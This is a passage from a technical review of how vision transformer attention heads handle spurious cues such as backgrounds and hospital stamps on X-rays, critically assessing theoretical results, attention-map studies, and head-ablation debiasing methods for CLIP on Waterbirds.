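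In this theorem, the "optimal" token is the most predictive one, given the values and the training label. It need not determine the label, and the theorem has no separate category for spurious tokens, so a lake patch with the highest score counts as optimal.

In the worked example, the optimal patch is the cue in 95% of the images and the object in the other 5%. The example allowed only one score for each kind of patch, so the head couldn't favour the optimal patch in every image. Real tokens differ from image to image, and with enough dimensions the query can use accidental details to score the bird highest in the exceptions alone. The head then fits every training image, but in a new picture of a duck in a forest it will probably attend to the forest. This would be memorisation through attention, although Tarzanagh and colleagues don't discuss that case.

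Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove a more reassuring theorem in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*. Their network has one attention layer followed by a small two-layer network, and training changes the values as well as the attention. Every token is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. Two patterns determine the label by majority vote, so an image with more tokens of the first pattern than of the second belongs to the first class. The other patterns have no effect on the label. Given enough training images, a suitable starting model and a large enough majority for the winning pattern, the network makes no errors on new data, and its attention weights concentrate almost entirely on tokens of that pattern.

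Here the "relevant" tokens do determine the label, because Li and colleagues built the data that way. But the theorem doesn't model a background pattern that usually accompanies one class, so it can't show that attention would concentrate on the object rather than on such a cue.

Li and colleagues included a spurious background in an experiment with a deeper transformer. They placed 90% of the birds but only 10% of the aeroplanes on pictures of plants, then tested the model with both backgrounds equally common in each class. Accuracy rose as they removed more background tokens, which suggests that attention had not learned to ignore the background by itself. However, removing irrelevant tokens also helped in another of their experiments, where the backgrounds were random, so the spurious correlation may account for only part of the gain.

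Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, study how attention behaves when a fraction of the training labels are wrong. Each image contains one token with a strong signal of its true class, some tokens with weak signals, and others with only noise. One of the weak-signal tokens points to the wrong class. As in the work of Tarzanagh and colleagues, the values come from a fixed classifier and training changes only the attention.

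The outcome depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If the signal is very strong, attention selects the right token in every image and the model never fits the wrong labels. If it is somewhat weaker, attention selects different tokens in the mislabelled images and the model fits their labels too, yet it still does well on new data. Sakamoto and Sato call this benign overfitting. The model fits the training set early but takes far longer to learn the class signal well enough to generalise.

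"Relevant" again refers to the true class, even where the recorded label is wrong, and the model contains no spurious cue. But the result suggests how a head might treat one. For a head that responds to the background, a waterbird on land is like a mislabelled picture. The head could follow the background in general and memorise the exceptions. This time the overfitting would do harm, because the strong signal is the wrong one to follow. The comparison is loose, because the bird agrees with the recorded label in every image of a correctly labelled collection, while no token in the data behind this result does so.

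Sakamoto and Sato also compare their work with eight earlier papers on attention in classification. The token types in that comparison are either optimal and non-optimal, or relevant, weakly relevant and irrelevant. A theorem about spurious cues would need two informative tokens, one that always agrees with the label and another that usually agrees but is easier to learn. It would also need to let the values and attention change together, as they do in a real network.

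## What attention maps show about single heads

Theory does not settle how the heads of a trained transformer divide their attention between an object and a cue. The most direct way to find out is to plot each head's attention weights over the image. Two studies did this for images that contain printed text alongside the relevant content, and both describe heads that specialise in the text. Both also switched heads off to see whether the model's output changed.

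### Heads in a chirp detector

A chirp is a signal whose frequency rises or falls steadily. Chirps occur in recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures and appear as sloping lines in a *spectrogram*, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Bahador and Lankarany (2025), in *Chirp Localization via Fine-Tuned Transformer Model*, generated 100,000 artificial spectrograms, each with a straight or curved chirp, random noise and some smoothing. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to predict each chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. The predicted start times had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones.

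Bahador then inspected by eye the attention maps of individual heads in such a model. Besides the chirp, the pictures contained axis labels, a title and a colour bar, which shows what the colours mean. Bahador lists 13 heads in the first four layers that each attended to one feature other than the chirp. One attended to text, another to the colour bar, and several to a single edge or corner of the plot. Some heads in layer 4 and in layers 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp. The remaining heads either attended to the chirp along with other things or did not attend to it.

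The model computes its answer from the class token, but Bahador removed that token from the maps and averaged the weights over the patches. The maps therefore show how patches exchange information with each other, but not what information the class token receives from them. Bahador also rescaled every map so that its smallest weight became 0 and its largest became 1. This can make a head with weights between 0.004 and 0.006 look just as selective as one with weights between 0 and 0.3.

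Bahador measured how much each head mattered by setting its query, key and value matrices to zero and recording the change in the mean squared error. Removing a head from the first three layers raised the error by 0.11% on average, and removing one from layer 6 raised it by 0.34%. Bahador concludes that the deeper heads matter more to the task. That may be right, but both effects are tiny compared with the variation of about 10% in test error between passes through the data when Bahador and Lankarany trained their model.

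The average for the first three layers covers all 36 heads, so it doesn't isolate the text and edge detectors. Bahador suggests that these layers matter little either because other heads can compensate or because the layers' features are unimportant, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides no evidence that the irrelevant heads do harm. Such evidence would be that predictions improve when one of these heads is removed, or get worse when the labels and colour bar are altered.

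The title and colour bar probably have nothing to do with where the program placed the chirp, so the text is probably not a spurious cue here. Some of the supposedly irrelevant heads may also be useful. The start time is a distance from the left edge of the plot, so a head that finds that edge could help. The experiment could be turned into a study of spurious cues by giving late chirps longer titles in the training set and removing that correlation in the test set.

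### A head that attends to the corners of X-rays

In medical images, printed text can predict the diagnosis. Hospital software stamps codes and patient numbers on X-rays, and the audits by Zech, DeGrave and their colleagues had shown that classifiers can pick up signs of which hospital an image came from. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for heads that might be responsible. They ran a ViT-Base model pretrained on ordinary photographs on 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, and recorded how each of its 144 heads distributed the class token's attention.

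They measured how widely a head spreads its attention by the entropy of its weights $a_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Attention entropy is 5.28 for a head that spreads its weight evenly over all 196 patches and 0 for a head that puts it all on one patch. Three heads, L7H2 (layer 7, head 2), L9H3 and L8H10, had entropies below 3.0. The entropy of L8H10 was 2.88, the same as for an even spread over about 18 patches. L8H10 also put a weight of 0.346 on a single patch, while no other head put more than 0.124 on any patch. That patch showed part of the text "D CLINO", which a hospital had stamped in the top left corner.

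To check the other images, Muhumuza and Kalenzi divided the average weight of the nine patches in the top left corner by the average weight of the 36 patches in the centre, where the lungs are. They called the head's behaviour spurious if this ratio exceeded 2, which it did in 123 of the 200 images (62%). The ratio averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the others. They report a highly significant difference (p < 0.0001), but a large difference was guaranteed because they had used the ratio to form the two groups.

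A high ratio can also come from a small denominator. In the affected images, the nine corner patches received an average weight of 0.0164 each, or about 15% of the head's attention in total. An even spread would give them 4.6%. Since the ratio was above 2 in each of these images, the 36 central patches averaged less than 0.0082 each, or less than 30% in total. More than half of the head's attention therefore went to neither the corner nor the centre, which doesn't fit the description of L8H10 as "a dedicated annotation-reader". Muhumuza and Kalenzi also write that the head places 34.6% of its attention on annotation patches in 62% of the images, but the 34.6% comes from a single X-ray.

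### Text or contrast?

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then edited the images to find out what draws the head's attention. When they covered the corner with uniform grey, the head's attention to it went up. They suspected that the grey square stood out from its surroundings, so they switched to *inpainting*, in which a program fills the area with texture that matches the tissue around it. Attention to the corner then fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others (0.99).

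This is good causal evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. But part of the rise in lung attention is automatic, because a head's weights sum to one. If the corner lost its whole 15% and the other patches shared it in proportion to their weights, each of those weights would be multiplied by about 1.2.

L8H10 seems to detect contrast in general rather than text specifically, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi themselves call it a "corner-contrast detector" in places. They found that the affected images had more contrast in the corner than the others but no more edges (p = 0.622), although text would normally add edges. The head also attended to a blank grey square. And the model had been trained on photographs, so it couldn't have learned to associate hospital stamps with a disease.

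A head could also have learned to respond to text because some ImageNet pictures have watermarks. It would then be a real text detector, but one unrelated to diagnosis. Pasting plain shapes and scrambled letters of equal contrast into the X-rays, in the corner and elsewhere, would help distinguish these possibilities.

The pattern also appears in another dataset and two other networks. On 200 X-rays from the NIH collection, the same head passed the threshold in 158 images (79%). In two other transformers, DeiT-Base and ViT-Large, Muhumuza and Kalenzi found a head that passed it in 88% and 80% of the original X-rays, respectively, with lower average ratios of 11.8 and 16.2 in the affected images. They conclude that such heads are a universal property of this family of models. Three models are few for such a claim, and they picked one head from each model after searching all its heads. Heads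 that detect contrast would explain these results as well as heads that read text would.

They also tested whether fine-tuning on X-rays removes the behaviour. In the first test, they updated only the last two of the twelve layers, and 122 of the 123 affected images remained above the threshold. The head is in layer 8, so neither it nor the earlier layers that supply its input were updated, and its attention could not have changed. Something else, such as a difference in how they processed the images, must explain why one image fell below the threshold.

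In the second test, Muhumuza and Kalenzi updated all the layers, and the number of affected images went from 123 to 125. They suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour because the text helps to predict the disease. Two extra images are very weak support for this, especially as the average ratio over all the images fell from 35.6 to 29.2. They also didn't measure whether the text predicted the diagnosis in their training images. Training used 200 images, 15 passes and a low learning rate, so the behaviour might have persisted even if it was useless for the task. They acknowledge that the training set was small and propose comparing models trained with and without the annotations.

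### Weight and contribution

An attention map shows a head's weights but not the vectors it copies, so a head that reliably attends to the annotation may still pass on very little from it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\alpha_i W_{VO} z_i$, instead of the weight alone.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.35 to a patch with an annotation and 0.05 to a patch of lung. Suppose also that the vector it copies from the annotation has length 0.1, while the one it copies from the lung has length 1.

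| Patch | Attention weight | Length of the copied vector | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| Lung | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.050 |

An annotation that is seven times as bright as another image patch on the attention map still contributes less to the head's output if the vector copied from it is less than a seventh as long as the one copied from the other patch.

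The direction of the vector also matters. For example, the score for pneumonia might depend only on the first of two coordinates, while the head copies (0, 1) from the annotation and (0.6, 0.8) from the lung, both vectors of length 1. The annotation then adds 0.35 × 0 = 0 to the score, and the lung adds 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. This calculation covers only the head's direct contribution.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi report attention weights but not the vectors that L8H10 copies. Until someone measures the vectors, nobody knows how much the bright corner adds to the head's output.

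### Bright patches with little in them

A trained head can put large weights on patches that contribute almost nothing, because softmax makes every head distribute its full weight on every image. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) describes a small vision transformer in which some heads put most of their weight on uninformative background patches. The vectors that the heads copied from these patches were unusually short, so the tokens changed little. The researchers call this a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing.

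Some background patches have a different role. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a large self-supervised successor to DINO. About 2% of its patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as those of the others, and they received heavy attention. These tokens appeared mostly where a patch resembled its neighbours, as in a plain background.

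These tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch. A linear classifier could identify a patch's position from its token 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% for the unusual ones. The unusual tokens contained far more information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise types of aircraft from a single patch token, it was right 79.1% of the time with an unusual token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. They infer that the network reuses spare background patches to store information about the image. A bright spot in the sky on an attention map may therefore come from a head collecting information about the aeroplane.

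Darcet and colleagues then trained models with a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The unusual patch tokens disappeared, the attention maps became smoother, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed much of this but found that small models can have these unusual tokens too. It also found patches that drew heavy attention without long vectors, so checking token length isn't enough to rule out a misleading map.

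The location of these bright spots can be arbitrary. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced them in a CLIP model to a few units in the MLPs. By copying the activity of these units to other patches, they could move the bright spots anywhere, even into the shape of a heart. When they moved them to an extra blank token outside the image, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they deleted the activity instead, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The model needed to store the information somewhere, but the attention map could change greatly without affecting accuracy. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar result in multimodal language models, which gave nearly the same answers after patches that absorbed much of the attention were removed.

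*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that two heads with the same kind of attention map can do different things. In some heads of DINOv2, the vector from the bright patch was less than a fifth of its usual length, and setting it to zero changed the final patch representations very little. In other heads, setting the vector to zero changed those representations a great deal, but replacing it with the corresponding vector from another image changed them much less. These heads add nearly the same vector to every image, so what they add does little to help the model tell images apart.

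Fesser and colleagues also found that certain heads in DINOv2 concentrate on one token for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never do. A head that looks highly specialised may therefore often be idle. L8H10 doesn't fully match this pattern, because idle heads tend to favour plain patches and L8H10 favours contrast. The same swaps would show whether it is idle, and they require only the model and some images.

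Attention maps are still useful for choosing which heads to test. A head can't copy much directly from a patch that gets almost no weight, unless the copied vector is very long. The maps also contain information about where objects are. After Jiang and colleagues moved the bright spots out of the image, a method that outlines objects from attention maps improved by 5 points on a standard measure of overlap.

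### Why removing the head changed so little

Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether L8H10 affects the diagnosis by removing it from two existing X-ray classifiers. The first was a vision transformer fine-tuned on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to choose between five labels, such as pneumonia and "no finding". Removing L8H10 changed the label for 10 of the 200 images. The label changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head attended to the corner and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). In the second classifier, which detects only pneumonia, the label changed for one image (p = 0.435).

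They then removed L7H2 and L9H3 from the first classifier as well. This changed 10% of the labels, but again labels changed no more often in the affected images (9.8%) than in the others (11.7%; p = 0.532). They conclude that many heads carry the annotation signal, so removing a few makes no difference, and that the signal is "completely invisible to output-level evaluation".

Transformers often carry the same information in several places, so this could be true. But a classifier that ignores the annotation would give the same results, because removing heads would disturb a few predictions about equally in both groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi reject this explanation because their edits showed that the signal is present. The edits showed that the corner affects where a head attends, but not whether it affects the diagnosis.

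The three-head test adds less evidence than it seems to. L7H2 and L9H3 qualified only because their attention was concentrated, and their largest weights were about 0.09. Muhumuza and Kalenzi give no evidence that either head attends to annotations, so removing them may have taken out nothing related to the text.

Another problem is that the test images came from a different collection than the classifier's training images, so the classifier may never have learned what their stamps predict. Even a classifier that relied heavily on its own hospital's stamps could be unaffected by these. The study also sorted the images by the head's attention in the original model, and the head may behave differently after fine-tuning on CheXpert.

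Finally, the label changed for 6 of 123 affected images and 4 of 77 others, too few changes for a precise comparison. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from 7 percentage points lower for the affected images to 6 points higher.

Editing the text annotation in the image and measuring how the diagnosis changes would settle the matter. If twenty heads carry the signal, removing one may have no effect, but erasing the text removes the signal from all twenty.

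| How the classifier uses the annotation | Effect of removing L8H10 | Effect of editing the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on it mainly through L8H10 | Diagnoses change mostly in annotated images | Diagnoses change |
| Relies on it through many heads | Little specific effect | Diagnoses change |
| Does not rely on it | Little specific effect | Diagnoses stay the same |

The results so far fit the second and third rows equally well. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had both the inpainted images and the classifiers, but they don't report the classifiers' diagnoses for those images. Without this simple behavioural test, their claim that behavioural testing can't find the problem is premature. For now, non-reliance seems more likely, because it doesn't require hidden carriers and there was little reason for the classifiers to learn these particular stamps.

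A fair test would use a classifier whose training images had stamps that predicted the diagnosis. The researcher would erase the stamp from some X-rays and, in others, replace it with one from a hospital where the disease is more or less common, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped left-right markers. As a control, the researcher would make equally large edits to areas without text. If the diagnosis changes with the stamp, the researcher can give the classifier the original X-ray but replace the output of L8H10 with the head's output for the edited one. The share of the change in diagnosis that this reproduces measures how much of the classifier's reliance on the stamp passes through that head.

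## Experiments that switch heads off or edit them

When Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed a head from an X-ray classifier, few diagnoses changed, but nobody had first shown that the classifier relied on the hospital stamps. The Waterbirds dataset suits such experiments better because CLIP clearly relies on the background there. A researcher can remove a head and check whether CLIP's accuracy still depends as much on the background.

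### Splitting the score among the heads

CLIP gets the image vector by multiplying the final class token, the running sum of head and MLP outputs, by a learned matrix $P$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so Gandelsman and colleagues can split up the image vector as well:

$$M_{image}(x) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h} + \sum_{l} P m^{l}, \qquad c^{l,h} = P\,o^{l,h}$$

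The vector $c^{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. The score that decides between two classes, the image vector's dot product with $d = u_{water} - u_{land}$, splits in the same way:

$$M_{image}(x)\cdot d = P z_0^0\cdot d + \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h}\cdot d + \sum_{l} P m^{l}\cdot d$$

Suppose a photo shows a sparrow in front of a lake. The heads that respond to the bird add −0.03 to the score, the heads that respond to the scenery add +0.05, and everything else adds −0.01. The total is +0.01, so CLIP classifies the photo as "waterbird". If a researcher replaces the output of the scenery heads with its average over many images, which we assume adds 0, the total becomes −0.04 and the classification changes to "landbird".

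CLIP also rescales the class token before multiplying it by $P$. Gandelsman and colleagues measure the scaling factor for each image and include it in $P$, which keeps the sum exact. But the factor depends on all the heads, so removing one would change it slightly.

They first checked which parts of CLIP contribute directly to its output. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically. They therefore studied the 64 heads in the last four of ViT-L's 24 layers. The earlier layers may still matter a great deal, because the late heads process tokens that the earlier layers have changed.

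### Labelling heads with text

Head contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so one can describe them in words. The algorithm for this, TextSpan, draws on a pool of 3,498 short descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT. For each head, it works in rounds:

1. Compute the dot product of every description's vector with the head's output for every image.
2. Choose the description whose dot products vary most between images.
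3. Subtract the component along that description from all the outputs and from all the other descriptions.
4. Repeat with what is left.

The subtraction stops the algorithm from choosing near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "indoors" at (1, 0), "kitchen" at (0.9, 0.44) and "red" at (0, 1). The variances of the outputs along these directions are 9, 7.5 and 1, so the algorithm chooses "indoors" first. After the subtraction, the variance is 0.19 for "kitchen" and still 1 for "red", so the algorithm chooses "red" next.

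Many of the late heads in ViT-L turned out to have a recognisable theme. (Layers and heads count from zero.)

| Head | Theme | Examples of descriptions chosen |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | Geographical location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L22H2 | Kind of place | "Urban park greenery", "Tranquil boating on a lake" |
| L23H12 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
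| L22H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| L23H10 | Number of objects | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

Anyone who wants to reuse the texture head should check its number first, because the appendix lists the same five descriptions under L22H0.

Other heads have no obvious theme. The top descriptions for L22H5 include "Harmonious color scheme" and "An image of cheeks". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may encode nothing coherent, encode something missing from the pool of descriptions, or make sense only in combination with other heads. The pool also influenced the labels that other heads received, since the researchers asked ChatGPT for more colours and letters after seeing these themes in early results.

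A test of the descriptions kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 descriptions could express and replaced everything else in CLIP with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This result is limited support for the descriptions, because a head in ViT-L copies vectors of only 64 numbers. Its output can therefore vary in at most about 64 independent directions, and almost any 60 descriptions would cover most of them. Stronger evidence is that ChatGPT's descriptions did better than random directions at every set size tested, down to ten per head.

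### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, picked out the heads that seemed to encode geographical location or kind of place, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages, without retraining anything. The table shows CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds before and after this change.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
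| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Worst group | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Worst group, best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. In ViT-L, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 57.7%, so a gain after an ablation does not by itself show that the removed heads carried background information. Removing the location heads beat the control by 15 points in ViT-L, but by only 5 in ViT-B and 6 in ViT-H.

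The control is strict because the best of five attempts will usually look better than a typical attempt. Random heads may also include some that carry the background. If ten of the 64 late heads did, a random set of ten late heads would contain at least one of them 84% of the time. Reporting the average of the five attempts would have been useful, as would testing random heads that contribute as much to the score as the location heads do.

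Random ablation might also help for a reason unrelated to backgrounds. Any ablation that happens to shift all the scores towards "landbird" will raise accuracy for landbirds on water and lower it for waterbirds on land. In ViT-L these groups start at 47.7% and 66.2%, so a shift alone could raise worst-group accuracy to somewhere between the two, and the random result of 57.7% is in that range. A shift can't explain the result for the location heads, because both groups improved in all three models.

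Comparing accuracy on the same type of bird across backgrounds gives a more direct measure of reliance. In unaltered ViT-L, accuracy on landbirds is 47 points higher on land than on water, and accuracy on waterbirds is 27 points higher on water than on land. Removing the location heads reduces these differences to 22 and 14 points. In ViT-H, they fall from 25 to 10 and from 33 to 19. The background therefore lost about the same share of its influence in both models, although ViT-H's worst-group accuracy rose by only 6 points. ViT-H's remaining problem is that it classifies too many birds as landbirds, even on water.

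Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2% in ViT-L and from 77.0% to 84.1% in ViT-H. For ViT-B, the paper reports a rise from 76.7% to 83.8%, but its group figures imply a rise from 71.7% to 77.0%.

### Where the remaining influence comes from

The 22 points that remain for landbirds in ViT-L show that the background still affects the prediction in other ways. For example, if L22H2 writes information about the lake into the class token, the heads in layer 23 can still use it, because the ablation only removes L22H2's own term from the final sum.

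Heads labelled "animals", for example, may also copy information about the lake from the bird's own patches, or other heads may duplicate what the location heads carried. One could separate these explanations by replacing a head's output during the computation, letting the change affect later layers, and comparing the result with the direct ablation.

### Locate-Then-Correct

Reading descriptions takes time, and two people may disagree about which heads encode location. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, replaced the reading with a calculation that they call Locate-Then-Correct:

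1. For each image, compute how much each head contributes to the score of the class that CLIP chose, compared with the other class.
2. Record only the head with the largest contribution.
3. Take the mismatched images, in which the background suggests the wrong bird, and separate those that CLIP classified wrongly from those that it classified correctly. In each set, calculate how often each head made the largest contribution.
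4. For each head, subtract its share among the correct answers from its share among the wrong ones. A large positive difference marks a spurious head and a large negative one marks a class head.
5. Replace the output of the spurious heads with its average, and amplify the output of the class heads.

(The paper's formulas leave it unclear whether the first step uses the chosen class or the true class, but the contrast in the fourth step makes sense only for the chosen class.)

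The method uses mismatched images because the bird and the background in them point to different answers. Suppose head A makes the largest contribution in 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the correct ones, head B in 10% and 60%, and head C in 30% and 25%. Subtracting the share for correct answers from the share for wrong ones gives +45, −50 and +5 percentage points. The cut-off is one divided by the number of heads that ever make the largest contribution, which for three heads is 33 points, so the method ablates A, amplifies B and leaves C unchanged.

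For the amplification, Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Each difference gives a pair of texts, and the difference between their vectors, scaled to length one, gives a direction $u$. They then change the output $z$ of each class head to

$$z + u\,\langle z, u\rangle$$

This doubles the output's component along $u$. Each edit acts on the result of the previous one, so if the list contains three nearly identical differences, that component grows about eightfold.

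Amplification helps without removing any information about the background. In the sparrow example, the bird heads added −0.03 and the scenery heads +0.05. Doubling the bird heads' contribution changes the total score from +0.01 to −0.02, so CLIP gives the right answer even though the lake still adds as much as before.

Yeo and colleagues compared their method with unaltered CLIP and with three other methods that need no retraining: ablating hand-labelled heads, Roboshot (which edits the whole image vector) and Ortho-Cali (which edits the text vectors). The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

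| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablation of hand-labelled heads (TextSpan) | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Roboshot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| … ablation only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| … amplification only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| … both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

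Amplification accounts for most of the gain in every model. Compared with ablating hand-labelled heads, ablating the heads identified by the calculation was no better in ViT-B, slightly better in ViT-H and 10 points worse in ViT-L. In ViT-L, the calculation identified only one head to ablate, L23H14. Its TextSpan descriptions include "An image with dogs" and "Majestic soaring birds", so someone searching for location heads would have passed over it.

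The choice of heads to amplify matters. Amplifying random heads while ablating others did great damage, and applying the same kind of amplification to the whole image vector left worst-group accuracy at 43% to 46%.

### How much better it is

Locate-Then-Correct's lead over ablating hand-labelled heads depends on which paper's figures are used. Gandelsman and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 72.9% for ViT-L after ablation, but Yeo and colleagues got 61.8% when they reran it. Locate-Then-Correct beats the original figure by less than two points, and overall accuracy is practically the same (84.1% against 84.2%). The two papers also report different worst-group accuracies for unaltered ViT-H (37.2% and 50.3%). Differences in the class sentences or the choice of heads could explain some of these discrepancies.

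The abstract claims a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over methods that need no retraining, and *Locate then Correct*, the version accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats the claim. The 2025 Waterbirds results don't support it in general. The gain over the best rival for each model was 5.2 points in ViT-B, 1.3 in ViT-L and 10.6 in ViT-H. The relative gain exceeds 50% only in comparisons with weak results, such as those of the unaltered ViT-L or of Ortho-Cali, which failed in ViT-H.

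Accuracy can also fall in other groups even when worst-group accuracy is high. With Locate-Then-Correct, ViT-B had a worst-group accuracy of 73.3% and an average of 74.6%. Because these figures are so close, accuracy on landbirds on land can't have exceeded about 79%. Gandelsman and colleagues had measured 96.1% for that group in unaltered ViT-B, so the correction probably made the model misclassify many ordinary pictures it had previously got right. ViT-L doesn't show this problem.

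The texts used for the amplification raise another doubt. Yeo and colleagues give "water background" and "land background" as an example of such a pair. If the real list contained pairs like this, the method would amplify any trace of the background in the class heads, which is the opposite of its purpose. In the appendix, they prompt a language model for "true visual differences" between the birds, which should produce descriptions of bills and feet, but the model might well include habitat. With three different lists, the average worst-group accuracy was 73.6% in ViT-B, 74.4% in ViT-L and 66.7% in ViT-H, so the exact wording matters most for the largest model. Running the method with descriptions of body parts alone would settle the question.

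Locate-Then-Correct also needs labels for both the bird and the background, to identify the mismatched images. Yeo and colleagues searched for the heads in 240 mismatched images out of 4,795, which are the counts of the Waterbirds training set, although the paper calls it a validation set. They report that a fifth of the labels can be enough. When they used CLIP's guesses for the backgrounds instead, worst-group accuracy stayed high in ViT-L (75.5%) and ViT-H (73.7%) but fell to 61.8% in ViT-B. When they searched all the images, not just the mismatched ones, the method misidentified a background head in ViT-B as a class head and amplified it, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. The method can therefore correct a cue with little effort, but only if the cue is already known.

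The method can be combined with retraining. Yeo and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors, giving extra weight to the mismatched images, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.6% with ViT-L. Editing the heads as well raised this to 89.6%.

### From Waterbirds to natural photographs

Yeo and colleagues also applied the spurious heads they had found in Waterbirds to CounterAnimal, the set of wildlife photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. The table shows accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds.

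| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| Ablation of hand-labelled heads | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

The gain of 0.2 points in ViT-L is about 12 of 5,926 photographs, and the largest gain, 1.1 points in ViT-H, is about 65. Locate-Then-Correct was the only method tested that didn't lower accuracy, but these gains are too small to show that it corrected much.

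This may be partly because there was little to correct. For ViT-B/16, Agarwal and colleagues had attributed errors to the background in only 3.4% of the photographs with uncommon backgrounds. CounterAnimal also has 1,000 possible answers, and the researchers could prepare text pairs for only a few of the confusions between them. The losses from hand-labelled ablation are easier to interpret. With so many classes, the location heads seem to carry information that helps identify animals, so removing them discards legitimate evidence along with the spurious cue.

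### Heads that link the background to the bird

Yeo and colleagues noticed that other heads encoded the background better than the ones they had ablated in Waterbirds. They repeated the search with CLIP naming the background instead of the bird. In ViT-B, this search found head L11H6, whereas the original had found L10H10. In ViT-L, it found L22H2, which TextSpan had labelled with parks and lakes.

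Removing these new heads made CLIP much worse at naming the background. Removing the original ones had a smaller effect, and it also cost little when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the original heads encode the association between background and bird, and not the background alone. (For gender, the two searches found the same heads.)

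The geometry of CLIP's text space could explain this more simply. A head's effect on CLIP's answers about birds depends on its output along the direction between "waterbird" and "landbird", while its effect on answers about backgrounds depends on its output along a different direction, between "water" and "land". A head could carry information about a lake in the background but write it mostly along the bird direction. Removing that head would change the answers about birds and hardly affect the answers about backgrounds, even if the head represented no association between the two.

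Swapping the background behind the same bird would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the head encodes only the lake, its contribution to the bird score should change by about the same amount for every bird. If it encodes a link between the bird and the lake, the change should depend on which bird is in the picture. Under either explanation, the result is a reason not to choose heads by their descriptions, because the head that encodes the background most clearly may not be the one that misleads the classifier.

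### Removing heads without a cue in mind

Removing attention heads can improve CLIP even when the heads aren't chosen for a particular cue. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the entire image encoder for heads that make CLIP worse at matching pictures with captions. They multiplied a chosen head's attention weights on the image patches by 0.1, then rescaled all the head's weights to sum to one. A head that had placed 20% of its weight on the class token then places 71% there, so it takes little from the image.

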